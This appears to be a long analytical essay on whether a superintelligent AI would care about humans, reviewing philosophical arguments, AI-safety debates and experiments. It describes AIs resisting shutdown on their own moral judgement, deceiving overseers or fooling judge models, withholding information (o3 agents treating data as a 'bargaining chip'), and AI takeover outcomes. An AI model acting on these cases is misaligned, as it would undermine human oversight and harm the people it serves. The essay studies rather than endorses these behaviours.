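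The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that intelligence and moral concern are hard to separate in practice. He suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and to what else matters in a situation depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, most superintelligences might turn out moral even though an immoral one is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for often moving from the claim that bad goals are possible to the claim that they are likely. Dung replies to Railton that an AI could be excellent at noticing what matters morally and still have no motive to act on it.

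*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) tries to connect intelligence with goals more directly, arguing that organisms evolved to learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence already contains values. But these values are based on the organism's own needs, so a tiger's values don't include the welfare of deer.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might lead to kindness. Kindness might benefit the AI, the AI might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each was either insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design.

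In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) says an AI might share human values because it had discovered them itself, but not if people used those values to suppress its autonomy. This is plausible if morality is a set of norms that intelligent beings tend to develop while living together, since an AI might refuse to cooperate with people who mistreated it. It is harder to reconcile with the view that morality consists of truths that motivate everyone who knows them, because mistreating the AI would not make those truths false.

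### Petersen's argument from vague goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes a way an AI could come to behave well that does not depend on moral truths. He starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal exactly. For example, "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long and could never hold paper, and whether an ordinary clip counts if the AI has turned all the paper, and everyone who used it, into more clips. Nobody could program the answer to every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out its terminal goal for itself.

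This seems impossible, because if the AI corrected its goal by some standard, meeting that standard would have been its real goal all along. Petersen's solution is that the AI could aim for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together. People seem to do this when they start with a vague wish to be happy and gradually discover what they want. He then argues as follows:

- A coherent agent cooperates with its future self. The philosopher Sharon Street describes Hortense, who has the same indifference to future Tuesdays as Parfit's man. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday and must hire thugs to drag her there, because she will refuse to go when the day comes. She seems less like one agent than two agents at war.
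- Software can copy itself, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a different AI that continues its project.
- The AI is also continuing a project that its designers began. What they wanted therefore helps to settle what its goal is, and they wanted paperclips that people could use.
- There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either. The AI ends up looking for a goal that fits as well as possible with everyone's, and Petersen thinks such reasoning is plausibly just what ethics is.

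He gives the conclusion about a 30 per cent chance of being true. Each claim is plausible, but they all have to be true. Six independent claims, each 82 per cent likely, would have about the same chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to program in full. If someone could specify one exact kind of paperclip, and an AI built to make it could become superintelligent, people would still be in serious trouble.

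The step from future selves to designers is the least convincing. An AI has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will carry out its plans. That reason doesn't apply to its designers, who have already done their part. The AI could know exactly why they wanted paperclips without wanting the same thing, just as people know that sex evolved because it produces children and still use contraception. The lack of a sharp line between future selves and designers doesn't settle the matter, since day and night are different even though no exact moment separates them.

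It is also unclear whether everyone's goals can be made compatible. Petersen compares his result to Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the assumption that moral disagreements come from misunderstanding or too little time to think, and denies that different cultures build their ethics on a shared human core. If that is correct, an AI would still have to choose between people's goals, however long it reasoned about them.

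### A moral AI need not put humans first

Even if a superintelligence found the moral truth and acted on it, people would be safe only if that truth favoured keeping them alive. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though they do not advocate extinction and note that it might not involve harming anyone.

Häggström discusses a worse case that Bostrom described. If the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence should turn all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce far less, so the AI would replace them. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals and converting the other hundred billion galaxies. This would reduce the total pleasure only slightly, but an AI devoted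 only to pleasure would have no more reason to accept that loss than an indifferent AI has to spare Earth's sunlight.

A less extreme AI might value humans but also value animals and other AIs. People kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. An AI that gave a chicken's life one hundredth of the weight of a human life would see this as equivalent to 700 million human deaths a year, and might close the farms even if people objected. It might also consider the interests of AIs, which could far outnumber people.

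Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might follow. He has high confidence that it would put its own needs above those of humans, and low confidence that greater sentience brings greater morality. He expects superintelligences to differ from one another more than people do, so some could be crueller, and others kinder, than anyone can imagine. They might also protect creatures whose sentience is uncertain, as British law has done for lobsters and octopuses since 2022, although people still eat both. Van Belle says that he has no empirical evidence for the list and that his confidence levels are subjective, so the list is best read as a set of possibilities.

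He also expects a superintelligence to judge people by their conduct. In his sample scorecard, humanity gets high marks for the money it has invested in AI and poor marks for the purposes its AI systems serve. An AI that believed people should get what they deserve might treat some well and punish others.

Concern for humans could lead an AI to restrict them. The philosophers Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, ask whether an AI that shared human values would eventually have to police them. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that a more capable AI might have different moral duties from ours, just as a lifeguard has a duty to rescue a drowning child and a bystander who cannot swim does not. An AI that could prevent nearly every murder by watching everyone might have a duty to do so, unless people's privacy mattered more.

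A superintelligent AI might not accept human rules about AI either. A thought experiment in the magazine Mindplex describes a superintelligent robot that notices that people condemn violence except in "just wars", and respect conscious life except in the animals they eat. It then learns that they are about to switch it off, in accordance with their code of AI ethics. A robot with better moral judgement than theirs could decide that the code was wrong.

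A moral AI would have good reasons to share some knowledge, such as a cure for cancer, and to keep other knowledge secret. If it published simple instructions for making a deadly virus, and only one person in a hundred million wanted to use them, that would be 80 people worldwide. It might supply a vaccine against such a virus but hide the research behind it. Whether it would be honest about hiding the research depends on which moral theory is right. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer asking where his intended victim was, while an AI that cared only about consequences would lie whenever that did more good.

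A moral AI could therefore bring about any of the five outcomes. It might help people, or bargain with them because it thought their consent mattered. It might leave them alone out of respect for their independence. It might accept some human deaths as a side effect of a greater good, as governments do when they build motorways. Or it might replace humanity with something it considered better.

An essay from Oxford University Press concludes that trying to build a reliably friendly AI could leave people worse off than not trying. Designers would have to give the AI enough understanding to reason about values, and that reasoning could lead it to values in which humans do not matter.

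### What could settle the matter

Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could settle almost anywhere. If moral knowledge compels action, it would always settle in the same place. There might also be a limited number of places where it could settle, in which case designers would have to start the AI near a good one. To help find out which of these is right, researchers could train AIs to have different goals and see whether those goals became more alike as the AIs became more capable.

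The evidence so far slightly favours the orthogonality thesis. Dung notes that developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system excel at earning almost any reward. Some video-game agents have collected points by going round in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. But it is unclear whether developers could use such varied rewards to train an AI that solves a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some goals could produce such an AI, ability and goals would not be fully independent.

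If AIs converged on the same morality, that would not prove they had discovered a truth. Language models learn from much the same human writing, which might be why they agree. Agreement among AIs that had never read any human ethics would be stronger evidence, but if they agreed on something people found repugnant, it would be hard to tell whether they had discovered a truth or made the same mistake.

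Experiments are unlikely to bring philosophers to agreement. If a superintelligence were cruel, philosophers could still defend strong internalism by saying that the AI had never sincerely judged cruelty to be wrong. Kindness would not prove moral realism either, because it might be a result of the AI's training. Philosophers since Hume and Kant have argued about whether reason can set goals, and specialists are still almost evenly divided over internalism. A superintelligence might find an argument that convinced everyone, but people could hear it only after they had built the superintelligence.

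## The view that it would care because training made it care

An AI might also care about people because its developers trained it to. This view doesn't assume that moral truths motivate everyone who learns them. It is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because if an AI could have almost any terminal goal, it could have the goal of helping people. Developers would have to give the AI that goal and make it last. If they succeeded, the AI would spare people even if they couldn't pay, entertain or threaten it.

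### How developers give an AI a character

To predict what a good nurse says to a frightened patient, a language model must learn how kind people talk in the first stage of its training. It also learns how swindlers talk, and at that stage it can imitate both. Further training makes one character much more likely than the rest.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes a theory that a few dozen examples might be enough to train a model to care. In this theory, ideas such as "helpful" and "harmless" correspond to real differences between the characters a model can play, so the examples select the right character, and the model then applies the idea to cases they did not cover. According to the post, a model that has seen a few examples of harmlessness is uneasy about the Pentagon using Anthropic's models to help capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. The post nevertheless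 expresses doubt that the method would make a superintelligence safe.

Developers can also write down the character they want a model to have. A model whose prompt includes a promise to be honest tends to respond honestly, because honest statements usually follow such promises in human writing. Developers can collect the answers a model gives when its prompt includes a list of principles, then train it to answer the same way without the list.

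AI companies have a wide choice of characters for their AIs. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* compares them, at least if human-level AI arrives quickly, to a manager who hires the whole future workforce from candidates with far more varied personalities than humans have.

If a helpful character lasted, a superintelligence would routinely share its knowledge, since answering questions truthfully is a large part of what developers train assistants to do. Even the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who is very pessimistic about superintelligence, accepts in *Foom & Doom 2* that current language models generally seem nice. He finds it implausible that their niceness is only a front for scheming.

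### What Anthropic's constitution asks for

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wants its model Claude to have. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, point out that the constitution refers to Claude's personality and identity, and to Claude choosing well in situations that no rule covers. The constitution allows Claude some independence, but in their account people still set the ultimate goals and make the final decisions.

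Anthropic therefore asks Claude for both good values and deference. Deference lets people correct Claude if its values turn out badly, though if its values are good, people lose something whenever they wrongly overrule it. But deference also comes from training, and whatever made Claude's values go wrong might also undermine its deference.

A superintelligent Claude that deferred to humans would have a reason to explain itself. People can hardly make the final decision about a reactor design if the AI doesn't tell them the alternatives and what could go wrong with each.

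### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that clever AI agents would soon want to stay alive and get more control, so people could not keep them submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts". He said in Toronto in 2026 that people must make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

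A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own program, so it could delete the instinct to care. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that Hinton addressed this at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026. He said that a mother might want to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. Häggström's paperclip AI keeps its goal for the same reason, since it judges any change by the goal it already has. The reasoning is good, but it applies equally to an AI that is indifferent to people, so developers would have to instil the concern before the AI could resist changes.

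Hinton said most of the "super-intelligent caring AI mothers" would keep the instinct, and he expects them to protect people from the rogue ones.

KVIA reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an old friend of Hinton's, called this "the wrong way to frame it". *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) describes a panel with Hinton a year later, where she spoke of AI as a powerful tool that does harm if people don't wield it properly. They seem to disagree about what developers are building. Li describes a tool, which doesn't need to love its user, while Hinton has in mind a system that acts on its own intentions.

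Harrison Dupré objects in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that there may be no maternal instinct to copy. Many mothers don't bond immediately with their babies, and research suggests that they often learn attachment over time. This objection applies more to the word "instinct" than to the proposal, because developers might find a learned attachment easier to reproduce than an innate one. A more serious problem is that researchers have no reliable method of making a superintelligence put human safety first, as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes. Hinton describes the idea as "the best I can do here, so far" and has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

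The comparison also implies that people would have less control than Hinton suggests. A baby can get its mother up by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives. Babies also grow up and run their own lives, whereas Hinton's AI would want people to realise what one of his slides called their "full but rather limited potential". Mothers teach their children a great deal, but they also decide what a child is old enough to know. An AI like this might likewise share much of its knowledge but withhold anything it thought would upset or endanger people.

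### Raising an AI like a child

Mossakowski and Grass reverse the roles, making humans the parents and the AI the child. In 1950, Alan Turing had already compared training a machine to educating a child, but he had rewards and punishments in mind. Mossakowski and Grass think today's methods are still too much like Turing's. They compare the result to Freud's superego, a set of norms that a person adopts from others, with drives such as self-preservation still active underneath. A model trained this way may follow rules that it could never have worked out for itself.

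Mossakowski and Grass recommend "autonomy-supporting parenting", which begins with strong guidance and gradually hands decisions over to the AI, starting in limited areas. Developers would consider the AI's preferences when they set its rewards, negotiate its constitution with it, and discuss updates with it instead of announcing a shutdown. The AI would get more say as it proved cooperative. Mossakowski and Grass want it to have values of its own that it understands, because they expect an AI under permanent control to rebel once it can.

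This view leads to some testable predictions. An AI raised this way should be more stable than other AIs, deceive people less, and make better decisions in situations that neither its training data nor its constitution covered.

Mossakowski and Grass argue that the resulting peace would last, using a game theory idea called a Berge equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for the other. In Salib and Goldstein's game, selfish humans and a selfish AI attack each other and get a payoff of 1,000 each. If each wanted the other to do well, both would choose peace and get 3,000. But this requires each side to know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to provide it, and be able to detect a betrayal. Mossakowski and Grass say that current AI development meets none of these conditions.

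They admit that giving up control carries considerable risks. One is what Hinton jokingly calls the "Volkswagen effect", after the cars that recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI that wanted power, and knew cooperating would get it more, would cooperate until it had enough. Parents can't be certain of their children's motives either, but a deceptive AI could end up controlling infrastructure such as the power grid.

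Children start with tendencies that parents can build on, such as a wish for approval. Mossakowski and Grass suggest that an AI's design and early training could give it tendencies that serve the same purpose. Without them, an AI might not learn to care about people however patiently it was raised, just as a crocodile might not.

### Humility instead of love

An AI that loved people could still do them great harm if it was wrong about what they needed. In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) therefore wants developers to make AI humble, cautious and "multilateral", meaning that it seeks the support of others before it acts. He compares a humble AI to a philosophy professor teaching Kant, who could win any argument with the students but still accepts that one of them might be right about a passage. To stay humble, the professor can imagine an equally expert colleague who disagrees,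 and a superintelligence could imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it.

Schwitzgebel's case for caution applies even if the AI is well motivated. If all agents do what they think best, and any one of them can bring about some drastic change, a single dissenter can impose it on the rest. Suppose there are 100 well-meaning AIs, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the change is a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If they all waited for a majority to agree, the chance would be negligible.

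An AI that needed people's support would have a strong reason to share what it knew. Schwitzgebel rules out manipulation, so the AI would have to win people over with information and arguments, presenting both sides fairly. He also suggests including AIs with different views in the discussion.

Caution can also do harm, because an AI that tests a vaccine slowly and waits for everyone's approval lets people die in the meantime. The professor's method of staying humble might not help humans either, because an AI could take an imaginary superintelligence very seriously and ignore the students.

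Schwitzgebel also finds a model for such an AI in ancient Daoism, which he interprets as valuing the patterns of the world and letting things be. A Daoist superintelligence might regard people as a nature lover regards wild animals. One reader, Jared Harris, replied that this could lead it to preserve natural beauty against people's wishes, or to manage them without their knowledge. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. An AI that valued letting people be would also have little reason to teach them anything.

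### Whether a little care would be enough

These plans would not have to work perfectly if a very small amount of care could save people. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human ratings, argued in an exchange with Nate Soares that it might. He defines kindness as willingness to help weaker beings that already exist get what they want, and he measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind.

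Such tiny shares would still be large by human standards. A millionth of the Sun's output is more than 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even a trillionth is about 380 terawatts, roughly 19 times the power humanity uses now.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from many accidents that an AI would not share. For example, early humans needed to trade favours, could not tell exactly who their relatives were, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that having so many separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would have accidents of their own, some of which would probably also lead to kindness. Language models imitate people who are often kind, and they do well in training if they are kind to humans.

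Christiano takes more seriously the counterargument that humans evolved their kindness while they were not very clever, and evolution had little time to remove it afterwards. Developers, however, go on training an AI as it becomes cleverer. He accepts that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if being kind often reduced its rewards. He thinks such arguments could lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to about 50 per cent or somewhat less, but not close to zero.

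Soares agrees that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would do it that way. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, for example, would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that was slightly fond of humans might similarly prefer to spend its trillionth on an improved version of them.

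In If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky give more examples of care that goes wrong:

- The AI grants every wish, until somebody wishes for the destruction of humanity.
- It gives people a small world in which they can satisfy their spite and vengefulness as well as their love.
- It governs them by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
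- It counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous.
- It copies everyone's brain into a simulation and leaves the copies alone, and the first one to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these, because they don't expect the AI to care at all. They also warn that behaving nicely 95 per cent of the time wouldn't necessarily make an AI 95 per cent nice, or lead it to give people a respectable share of the future.

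Their examples make a good future look much less likely, but they do less to show that everyone would die. People might dislike living by the values of the 2020s forever, but they would be alive. Christiano mainly objected to confident predictions of extinction, and he agreed that handing the universe over to AI would be a grave decision even if everyone survived.

### Byrnes's argument for a ruthless superintelligence

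Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that training will not produce even a small amount of care unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough first. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) He begins by asking how an AI could do something as difficult as running an innovative company for years or inventing a new science. It could not do so by choosing actions at random, and he thinks only two explanations work.

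An AI might imitate people by predicting what a skilled human would do and then doing it. Or it might want certain outcomes and search for actions that produce them. Byrnes calls the second method "consequentialism" (he doesn't mean the ethical theory). He says such a search is ruthless by default because it looks for whatever works. An AI that wants its user to be happy may find that forcibly drugging the user is the surest method. If developers punish an AI for lying, it may learn only that getting caught is bad.

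Byrnes doesn't think this describes current language models. In his view, they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, and they aren't ruthless because most of those people aren't. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented farming, mathematics and industry with nobody to teach them, but he believes the models would fail. He concludes that either another kind of AI will become superintelligent and language models never will, or somebody will change language models so that they rely on search. He expects a ruthless superintelligence in both cases.

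If he is right, people can learn almost nothing about a superintelligence from the good behaviour of today's models, which also makes his forecast hard to test before it is too late.

People who commented on the essay questioned most of its steps. Some asked how Byrnes knew that there were only two ways for an AI to do impressive things. He answered that if there were another promising route to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would probably have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess but not a proof. Others pointed out that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language model training. If these models stayed kind as its influence grew, Byrnes's view would become harder to defend, though he would want to see reinforcement learning shape the models' behavior far more than imitation does, not just use more computing power.

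The most hopeful commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that developers could keep an AI nice by continuing to train its character while it learned. This commenter pointed out that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values. People also notice when succeeding at a task conflicts with what they care about, and an AI might do both.

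Byrnes replied that character training works only while a model stays close to human writing. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then told a lie, training a model to make that promise would have taught it to lie. An AI that had spent centuries inventing its own sciences would have drifted far from human writing, so its promises might no longer be a good guide to its behaviour. If developers used an older, unchanging model to judge it, he thinks the much cleverer AI would learn to fool the judge.

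Another commenter argued that honesty might be easier. Someone who only pretended to care about their friends would have to keep two stories straight and would probably end up with fewer friends. Developers can examine an AI much more closely than people can examine one another. Suppose a successful deception earns an AI 10 extra points in training, and getting caught loses it 1,000. An AI that wants only points should cheat when the chance of getting caught is below about 1 per cent, and otherwise behave as an honest AI would. Byrnes therefore expects training to favour the cheating AI slightly, or at best to reward the two equally. The commenter thinks the honest AI could do better, because safe opportunities to cheat could be very rare and constantly calculating when to cheat could be a burden. Who is right depends on how good the supervision is compared with the AI.

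A third objection is that Byrnes resembles someone who sees lasers getting stronger and predicts one of infinite power that will burn up the planet. Deep Blue considered only the chessboard, so it would not have given up a pawn to save humanity, but it didn't try to bribe the judges either. Byrnes agrees that narrow systems like this can be safe, but he expects people to build broader ones anyway. He also says that an AI can be indifferent to everyone it affects without being perfect at planning.

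Humans are the best evidence on both sides. Byrnes thinks the human brain also works by search and reward, yet most people care about others. He attributes this to innate social drives, which he thinks come from an unusual reward system that evolution found and nobody yet knows how to write for an AI. He is trying to work it out and thinks there is probably a solution. The commenter who defended honesty sees no need for a special mechanism, arguing that evolution favoured people who seemed to be good allies and that developers could favour AIs for the same reason. If so, Hinton's plan might need only good training and careful supervision, whereas on Byrnes's view it depends on discovering how to write that reward system.

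### What people would get from different kinds of care

If some concern for people did survive, humans might live on but lose their power in the world. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that this is a likely result of building human-level AI soon. Its author assumes that AIs would value people about as much as people would value a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Humans might not give the octopuses much, but they would be very unlikely to let them die out if saving them was safe and took almost no resources.

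People in that position could live very well. Factory-farmed animals suffer because they are useful, but *Permanent Disempowerment* argues that a fully developed superintelligence would have no use for humans, and so no reason to make them suffer for what they produce. The superintelligence could also run their world as well as their resources allowed.

Those resources might be enormous by present standards but a tiny part of what humanity could have had. The same essay estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them would be four galaxies. But people could never get the rest, and nobody living on humanity's share could grow into a mind as powerful as the AIs in charge. The author concludes that people should delay such AI, since a civilisation that waited 1,000 years to build it safely might keep far more.

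A reader commented that this outcome depends on a delicate balance, because people would die out if AIs cared slightly less, and their opinions would have real influence if AIs cared slightly more. But the kind of care also matters, since an AI could care a great deal about people and still not let them decide anything. The table shows how the kind of care would affect the result.

| What the AI cares about | Survival | Resources | Who decides |
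|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do with humans | Only if killing people or taking what they need isn't worth the effort | Whatever it leaves | The AI |
| The continuation of humanity | The species survives, but people now alive may not | A small share, perhaps much later | The AI |
| The welfare of people now alive | Yes, unless it is clumsy or in too much of a hurry | Enough for a good life | The AI, as a mother does |
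| What people want | Yes, unless they wish for something fatal | Enough to satisfy the wishes it recognises | People, within limits the AI sets |
| People's right to run their own affairs | Not guaranteed, since they may make fatal mistakes | Whatever they can claim or negotiate | People |

The outcome in the second row is a real possibility. The author's reply to a comment on *Permanent Disempowerment* suggests that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, or scan everyone's brain and rebuild them when convenient. Many people would not regard either as survival.

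The danger would be greatest early on, when sparing people would hinder the AI the most. If it wanted to build factories quickly, a faint concern for humans might not be enough to make it accept a delay, and if people could still threaten it, they might end up fighting. This is why Christiano, who thinks slight kindness is plausible, still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. One commenter on Byrnes's essay is gloomier, and puts the chance of avoiding doom at about one in six if somebody builds a superintelligence. Nearly all of that is the chance that it keeps people as something like house pets. Hinton has put the risk of extinction from AI within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent, and said in Toronto that he "optimistically" thought it was below 15. His figure is lower partly because it includes the possibility that no AI takes over.

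People might find it easier to learn what the AI knows after they lose power over it. An AI that people can still switch off has a reason to hide how it works. Once nobody could use that knowledge against it, even a slight wish to please people would be enough for it to answer their questions. But they couldn't force it to answer, and an AI that cared more about their happiness than their understanding might tell them whatever kept them content.

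## Whether today's AI systems help and share when nothing requires it

Today's AI systems usually help because someone asks them to, and developers trained them to do what people ask. That is weak evidence about whether they would share what they know without being told. Better evidence comes from cases where helping is optional and doesn't affect the model's own results.

### Ten agents with nothing to lose

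*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) sets up a case like this, in which ten AI agents work for an imaginary company for twenty rounds. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces, most of which other agents hold at first. A public directory shows who holds what. During its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as many times as it likes.

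An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, and it keeps its own copy. It earns money only from the tasks it submits, so it earns the same whether it answers a request or ignores it. However, every agent is instructed to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate with the others. To do this, an agent only has to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it has all four pieces. Each task then takes about two rounds, so the group should finish roughly 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that plays this way averages 204 tasks.

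The researchers tested eight models, running each five times with ten copies per run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79 per cent of the simple program's total. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent, while o3-mini, a weaker model from the same company, reached 50 per cent. General ability barely predicted the results, although eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong link.

A group could do badly because its members won't share or because they can't organise the work. To tell these apart, the researchers automated half of the exchange. In one version, the system sent every necessary request, and agents only had to answer and submit tasks. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and agents only had to ask and submit tasks. The table gives each result as a percentage of the simple program's total. The last column shows how output under the normal rules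 changed when agents earned a small bonus for sharing.

| Model | Normal rules | Requests automated | Answers automated | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | +74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | +10% |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | +191% |
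| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | +20% |

Three OpenAI models, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, did nearly as well as the simple program when the system answered requests for them, but very badly when they had to answer requests themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models understood the work and chose not to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed.

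The agents also wrote private notes before they acted. The researchers searched 8,807 of these notes for language about withholding information, bargaining with it or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such language in 39 per cent of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

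This is good evidence that o3 withheld information, but withholding can't explain its whole result. When o3's agents had to answer requests, they submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which they already held all four pieces, compared with all of them when the system answered for them. A selfish agent would have submitted those tasks in both versions, because they were its only source of income. Dealing with other agents' requests seems to have disrupted o3's own work as well.

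For o3-mini, overload is a better explanation than unwillingness. Under the normal rules it answered 95 per cent of requests, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes mentioned withholding. Its output collapsed when the system began sending requests every round.

### What a small reward changed

The bonus was $1,000 for each piece an agent sent, a tenth of what a task was worth. It almost tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, still half of what the simple program achieved. The models that already shared well hardly changed.

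If an agent gains nothing whether or not it shares, a very small reward can make it share. This fits the view that an AI would cooperate out of self-interest. But the experimenters could create the reward by changing the rules, while people dealing with a superintelligence would have to find something it wanted.

Other changes besides payment also helped. When the researchers spelled out the three steps of asking, sending and submitting, GPT-5-mini's output doubled and o3's rose by 83 per cent, so some agents had apparently not worked out what cooperation required. Hiding the other agents' earnings improved the results of most models, perhaps because seeing them made the work look like a contest. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 per cent fewer tasks when earnings were hidden, but its results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

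The experiment provides little direct evidence of how AI treats people, because every agent dealt with copies of itself. o3 routinely answered people's questions as a chat assistant, so a model that gives little help in one role can be helpful in another. All eight models date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents gave some unrequested help, sending slightly more pieces than the others had asked for. But they had been told to cooperate, so even the good results are limited evidence of whether AI systems help when nothing requires it.

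### Claude Opus 3 asks for readers

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, after interviewing it about its retirement. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model asked for a way to share its "musings and reflections" without people having to ask it questions. Anthropic suggested a blog, and Opus 3 agreed enthusiastically. The company planned to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Its staff choose the prompts, review each essay and post it unedited. They can veto an essay but expect to do so rarely.

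Opus 3 asked to tell people things they had not requested, rather than to be kept running so that it could serve users. That request is roughly what a motive to share would look like from outside.

This is weak evidence that Opus 3 wanted readers. It expressed the wish only when Anthropic asked about its preferences, and the blog was Anthropic's idea. Anthropic warns that such interviews are an imperfect guide, because the answers can depend on the context, whether the model believes the interview is genuine, and how much it trusts the company. Opus 3 also learned from human writing, in which retiring teachers and authors often hope to keep writing. A model playing a thoughtful character at the end of its career might give the same answer even if it had no lasting wish for readers.

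The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* argues that official talk of a model's preferences encourages vulnerable people to believe that chatbots are conscious, and that companies talk this way for publicity. This objection to how Anthropic presents its models could be right even if Opus 3's preference was stable.

Anthropic could test whether Opus 3's wish for readers is stable by repeating the interview many times in different words and offering alternatives, such as a private notebook or no further activity. If Opus 3 nearly always chose to have readers, the wish would be more than a product of one conversation. But wanting to publish reflections isn't the same as wanting to tell people what they need to know, so a superintelligence with the same preference might publish poetry and still withhold what it knows about physics.

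### When helping means giving something up

Opus 3 gave up nothing by asking for a blog. A harder test makes a model choose between helping and another preference, and Anthropic has run some tests like this. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the tests it ran before releasing the model in July.

In one test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly choose between two realistic tasks from a set of 3,640, then ranked the tasks based on its choices. Like earlier Claude models, Opus 5 preferred beneficial tasks to harmful ones. It also liked tasks that let it create something or decide how the work would turn out. *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, similarly reports that a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether models chose it. Harmful tasks were available in Anthropic's test, so Opus 5's choices are some evidence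 of a disposition to help.

Anthropic also had models choose between being more helpful and a change in their circumstances. Opus 5 chose the change more often than any other model tested, but rarely when doing so would cause harm. It most strongly preferred having a say in how Anthropic develops its successor, having its notes on its training considered, and being consulted about versions of itself without safeguards.

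Other models from the same company made different choices. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helping the user first. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 was more willing to give up some helpfulness for changes that benefited itself. Evidence about one Claude model is therefore a poor guide to whether the next will put users first.

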